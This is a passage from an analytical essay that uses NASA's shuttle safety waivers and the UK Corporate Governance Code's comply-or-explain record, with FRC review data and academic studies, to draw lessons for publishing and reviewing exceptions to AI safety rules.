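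The waiver system did not cover the decision to launch Challenger in the cold. Mulloy testified that no waiver was necessary because no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. He saw no need to tell the programme manager in Houston about the dispute. The Commission asked four senior officials whether they had known of Thiokol's objections, and all four said they had not.

### Waivers that nobody reviewed

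NASA cleared out many old waivers after the Challenger accident, and the National Research Council set up a committee to audit NASA's review of shuttle risks. But Kelly (2005) reports in *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* that NASA had nearly 6,000 waivers at the time of the Columbia accident, most of them in place since the clear-out. Columbia flew with twice as many waivers for flaws in critical systems as Challenger had.

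According to Kelly, the Columbia investigators, among others, said that managers could not understand every risk they were accepting because of the number and age of the waivers. One member of the Board told TIME that the waivers made "a pretty deep stack", though many were legitimate. The Board also found that only the most expert users could use the waiver section of NASA's problem database effectively.

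A waiver can stay in force after the facts behind it have changed, just as a company can repeat the same explanation in its annual report every year. The White House's rule that agencies certify their AI waivers every year is meant to prevent this, but it will work only if officials re-examine the reasons for each waiver before they sign.

When NASA finally reviewed its waivers, it cut them from 6,000 to about 500. Many of the removed waivers were duplicates or concerned parts that no longer flew, and a single type of problem could account for hundreds, so the number of waivers did not measure how dangerous the shuttle was. But the obsolete waivers did harm by making the serious ones harder to notice. After an engine malfunction in 1999, an independent team had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, made the risks of a launch "invisible" to managers.

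The shuttle programme had been approving waivers of its own technical requirements while also being responsible for cost and schedule. The Board recommended giving that power to an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," Board member Stephen Turcotte said, as Warwick reported.

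## The UK Corporate Governance Code and its record of comply or explain

Commercial companies listed in the UK must state every year whether they have followed the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for how boards of directors should work. A company may depart from any of the code's detailed provisions if it publishes its reasons, an arrangement known as comply or explain. Companies write these explanations for shareholders, who can vote the directors out, whereas NASA's engineers and managers wrote theirs for one another. The arrangement dates from 1993, so its record is longer than that of any AI rule. Compliance has risen substantially, but researchers and the regulator rated most of the explanations they graded as poor.

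### A voluntary code and a compulsory statement

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which now maintains the code, set up a committee in 1991 with the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession. They were worried that investors had lost confidence in company accounts, and scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's businesses added to the concern. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), chaired by Sir Adrian Cadbury, wrote a three-page code and recommended that companies either follow it or give reasons for each departure. The committee preferred this to a law because it thought a law would set a minimum standard and encourage boards to follow the letter rather than the spirit. It also warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not support the code.

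Companies could choose whether to follow the code, but they had to publish a statement on their compliance. The Stock Exchange planned to make the statement a condition of listing and to censure companies publicly where appropriate. The committee also wanted auditors to check the parts of the statement that they could verify objectively. By November 1994, all but one of 631 companies had included the statement in their reports, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Code of Best Practice*.

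The duty to comply or explain is now part of the UK Listing Rules, as Flockhart explains in *Corporate reporting FRC guidance on comply or explain reporting*. A company must say whether it followed every provision of the code throughout the year. If it did not, it must name the provisions it departed from, say for how long and give its reasons. A company can therefore depart from a provision without breaking the listing rules, as long as it discloses and explains the departure. The code also contains broad principles, on matters such as engaging with shareholders, that every company must apply.

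No official approves the reasons a company gives for not complying. The 1998 version, the Combined Code, left it to "shareholders and others to evaluate" them (quoted in Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, *Corporate Governance in the UK*, 2005). Shareholders elect the directors and lose money if the board is bad, so they have the power and a motive to judge. They can also accept an unusual arrangement at one company without changing the standard for the rest.

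### One provision, three answers

Provision 21 of the 2018 code recommends that a board bring in an outsider to help review its performance at least every three years. A board that only reviews itself may miss its own weaknesses or choose not to mention them. A company that hired an outside reviewer in 2022 and again in 2025 has complied, so it does not have to give an explanation.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) paraphrases a weak explanation from a company that had not had an outsider review its board. The company had used an anonymous questionnaire for an internal review, and considered this enough to get honest feedback. It did not say why it had not used an outsider, when one last reviewed the board, or whether it plans to use one again.

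In the FRC's example of a stronger explanation, the outside review had been due in 2021. Because so many directors had changed since then, a board committee decided each year that an outside review would be of limited benefit. The company held internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024 using a third-party survey, and said it would decide in 2025 how to carry out the next one. Shareholders can check this account against the list of directors and ask whether the board's membership is now stable.

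Shareholders might still reject the company's explanation. The company had put off the outside review of its board for more than three years and promised only to decide whether to hold one. A board with many new members may also need an outsider's view more than most boards do. The FRC graded how well the company explained its departure from the Code and left shareholders to decide whether the departure was wise.

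The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) gives five criteria for a good explanation. The company should describe the circumstances, give a convincing rationale for its alternative, consider the risks and how to reduce them, and say whether and when it intends to comply. The explanation should also be understandable and persuasive.

### Compliance and explanations from 1998 to 2004

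Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, then at the London School of Economics, followed 245 large non-financial companies from December 1998 to June 2004. They checked compliance with eight provisions of the Combined Code, including those on independent directors, audit committees and the length of executives' contracts. Average compliance with each provision rose from 76.7% to 91.4%. The share of companies complying with all eight rose from less than 10% to 56%.

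Compliance rose most where the Combined Code had asked for something new, which suggests that the code caused at least part of the improvement. The earlier code had accepted three-year contracts for executives, while the new one recommended a year or less. The share of companies meeting that provision rose from 35% to 80%. But the study had no comparison group of companies outside the code, and the collapse of Enron and WorldCom in 2001 and 2002 drew attention to corporate governance everywhere, which may also have raised compliance.

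Companies gave no reason for 17% of their departures from the Code, although the rules required one. The researchers called an explanation specific if it contained a checkable fact about the company's circumstances, and general if it did not. BBA gave a specific explanation in 1998, when it said it had not named a senior independent director because three non-executive directors had joined within the past year and the board needed time to settle. Reuters gave a general one in 1999, when it wrote that it considered such an appointment "unnecessary at present".

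For most provisions, about two departures in ten had a specific explanation, six had a general one and two had none. This count is generous because the researchers did not judge whether a specific reason made business sense. They checked the stated facts where they could and found some were wrong.

Arcot and colleagues also found that companies tended to give the same kind of explanation each year until they complied, rather than progressing from general explanations to specific ones. The average quality of explanations improved after 2001, but partly because companies with poor explanations began to comply sooner than those with good ones.

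Repeating an explanation is reasonable if the circumstances have not changed. GlaxoSmithKline gave its executives notice periods of two years instead of one, partly to protect its intellectual property, and that reason could hold for a long time. But if companies had been adjusting their boards to new circumstances, we would expect some that had complied to stop and explain why. Only one company in the sample did so with a specific reason that was not just temporary.

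### Whether shareholders used the reasons

The researchers suspected that shareholders paid little attention to explanations, and tested this with share prices. They compared companies that complied or gave specific explanations with companies that gave general explanations or none. The first group's shares returned 5% more a year, and adjusting for company size and the ratio of book value to market value widened the gap to more than 12%. Among companies that departed from the code, those that gave specific explanations also did better than those that gave none. If investors had used this information, they would have bought the first group's shares and sold the second's until most of the gap closed.

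The result is suggestive at best, because the period was short and included the end of the technology boom, and the researchers did not control for the tendency of rising shares to keep rising. Careful explanations may also be a sign of good managers rather than a cause of good results.

The supermarket chain Morrison shows what could happen when shareholders left a company's explanation unchallenged. It departed from six of the eight provisions, had no non-executive directors, and gave poor reasons or none for its departures. Its shareholders apparently did not object while the business did well. In 2004 Morrison took over its rival Safeway and then issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, followed by three more. By July 2005 its shares had underperformed the index of the largest British companies by almost 40%. Under pressure from shareholders, Morrison appointed its first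 non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September.

Independent directors are supposed to notice trouble before it shows up in the accounts, so good results are weak evidence that a company can do without them. Morrison's shareholders may have thought that an unusual board did not matter because the company was successful. NASA's managers made a similar mistake when they treated safe flights as evidence that a known fault was harmless. When Morrison's shareholders did act, they pressed for compliance rather than a better explanation. This is only one case, but the researchers thought it typical of how shareholders intervene.

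### What the FRC has found since 2020

Each year the FRC reads the reports of 100 randomly chosen companies. *Improving the quality of 'comply or explain' reporting* (2021) lists 74 departures in the 2020 sample and only four high-quality explanations. Sixteen companies had departed from Provision 9, under which a chair should be independent when appointed and should not also be the chief executive. None explained this satisfactorily. One wrote only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively".

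The FRC was more worried about departures that companies had not disclosed. Several companies claimed full compliance although they had departed from at least one provision. Under Provision 19, a chair should not stay on the board for more than nine years. One company's chair had been there for over twenty, but the company did not acknowledge a departure. A shareholder who read only the compliance statements would have missed these cases. The FRC found them by comparing the statements with the rest of the reports.

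The number of companies that disclosed a departure has since changed considerably.

| FRC review | Companies disclosing at least one departure | Companies disclosing none |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 36 |
| 2022 | 73 | 27 |
| 2023 | 63 | 37 |
| 2024 | 28 | 72 |
| 2025 | 25 | 75 |
| 2026 | 39 | 61 |

The last column is an upper limit on full compliance, because some companies still hide departures. A rise in disclosed departures can therefore mean that companies are reporting more honestly. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2021) records that the FRC expected more companies to disclose departures after its criticism.

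The sharp fall in 2024 was mainly due to changes in pensions. Provision 38, new in 2018, asked companies to bring executives' pension contributions into line with those of other staff. Most of the 2020 sample had not fully done so, and many companies could not do so at once because of existing contracts. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2024) attributes the fall mainly to companies moving away from those contracts, and by 2025 only three companies were still explaining a departure. In this case, comply or explain gave companies more time when they needed it, and most of them then complied.

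The latest figures come from the FRC's *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), published in November. The change in the rate of departures since 2025 is unlikely to be due to chance, because two random samples would differ by this much only about once in thirty times if the true rate had stayed the same. But this was the first review under a revised code, and small companies, which depart slightly more often, may have made up more of the sample. The most common departures concerned the chair's independence, the chair's tenure and yearly reviews of the board's performance.

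It is hard to tell how much explanations have improved. The FRC (2025) reported that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific reasons, but a year later it called their quality inconsistent. Its 2024 and 2025 reviews describe the quality but give no count to compare with the earlier four out of 74.

### Complying to avoid an explanation

The FRC now worries that companies comply too readily. In March, the FRC (2026) said that companies, investors and their advisers had become suspicious of departures from the code. As a result, some companies declare full compliance even where a different arrangement would serve shareholders better. Companies had told the FRC they feared that shareholders would vote against them if they explained a departure. Some investors, and some of the proxy advisers that recommend how shareholders should vote, have voting policies that follow the code.

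The complaint dates back to at least 2005, when the chairman of Informa, a publishing and events company, wrote to the *Financial Times* that some shareholder organisations at best ignored explanations and at worst criticised the company for not ticking every box. Unwanted compliance is hard to measure because a company that complies reluctantly makes the same statement as one that complies gladly. Much of the evidence comes from companies, which have an interest in less pressure from investors.

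Shareholders do not often defeat a board. *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026*, by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, counted ten pay reports at the largest 350 companies that drew at least 20% dissent, down from twenty a year earlier, and all ten still passed. These votes were about pay, not departures from the code in general, and a board may find even 20% dissent embarrassing enough to avoid.

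The FRC writes in its 2026 guidance that the code was never introduced as a compliance exercise. The Cadbury report only partly supports this. The committee wanted flexibility, but it also wanted shareholders to press for the code's "widespread adoption". It at first allowed smaller companies to give reasons instead of complying, but told them that they should aim for full compliance.

Publishing departures seems to have made them less common, though perhaps not in the way supporters of published reasons would hope. If investors react to the departure and barely read the explanation, a company gains little by writing a good one. Companies with sound reasons to depart then comply unnecessarily, and a company like Morrison can depart for years without a good reason as long as its profits hold up.

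### A code that became stricter

Revisions to the code have more often raised a standard after companies met it than relaxed one because companies departed from it. The Combined Code shortened the recommended length of executives' contracts, a 2003 review led to stricter tests of directors' independence, and the 2018 version added the provision on pensions.

Sir Win Bischoff, then the FRC's chairman, argued that comply or explain had let the code set higher standards than compulsory rules could, as Hinks (2015) reported in *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*. He said that 94% of companies in 2014 had complied with every provision or all but one or two. His argument is plausible, because a rule-maker can ask more of all companies if the few that a provision does not suit can explain why they depart from it. Cheffins and Reddy (2022) argue in *Thirty Years and Done* that the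 UK should instead abolish both the code and comply or explain, because as the code has grown, much of its content has become irrelevant and expectations of disclosure and compliance have escalated.

There are some signs of informal precedent. GlaxoSmithKline mentioned other companies' contracts when it explained its own. In 2026 the FRC's chief executive, Richard Moriarty, gave Marks & Spencer and British American Tobacco as examples of companies using the code's flexibility, according to Board Agenda's *UK watchdog highlights governance code flexibility* (2026). Both had kept their chairs beyond nine years, and a board that wants to do the same could now cite them. It would still need its own reasons to satisfy the FRC, which does not accept a chair's experience as enough, since every director should have experience.

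Arcot and colleagues proposed using the explanations to decide which provisions should become law. For each provision, they divided the number of specific explanations by the number of departures with no explanation. By 2004, about 98% of companies met the provision that non-executives should make up at least a third of the board, and the remaining companies more often gave no reason than a specific one. The option to explain was of little use there, so Parliament could have made the provision compulsory with little loss. For the senior independent director, specific explanations clearly outnumbered missing ones, which was a reason to keep the option. A regulator could use the same method on waivers from an AI rule if it had enough published reasons to grade.

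### Shareholders and the readers of AI exceptions

Morrison's shareholders acted late, but they could make the company change its board. Members of the public can only complain if they find a company's AI risk report or a federal agency's waiver unconvincing. In the EU, the Commission can reject an AI provider's reasons for not following the code of practice, but the public cannot read those reasons.

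Researchers can also compare British companies because they all report every year on the same numbered provisions. Each AI company writes its own safety framework, so a commitment that one company breaks may not appear in another's framework. The US government's yearly AI inventories are closer to the British model, though readers cannot always track an AI system from one year to the next.

The FRC's role is also unusual. It tests companies' explanations against published criteria and has caught false claims, which few shareholders would have had time to do. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are similar, but Anthropic apparently agrees to them voluntarily. The FRC is not harsh, however. It reads only a sample, and its guidance names Rolls-Royce as an example of a good explanation but quotes weak ones without naming the companies.

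Poor governance also affects shareholders more directly than a badly justified AI exception affects the public before an accident. Morrison's owners could see the damage in the value of their shares. People harmed by an unsafe AI system may never have dealt with its developer or known that it had published an explanation. The developer's shareholders would be poor substitutes for them, because shareholders could profit from an early release while other people bore most of the risk. British shareholders could vote and had their own money at stake, yet they seem to have given explanations little attention until something went wrong. Morrison could then appoint new directors, but a developer may have no comparable way to undo the harm from a model it has released.
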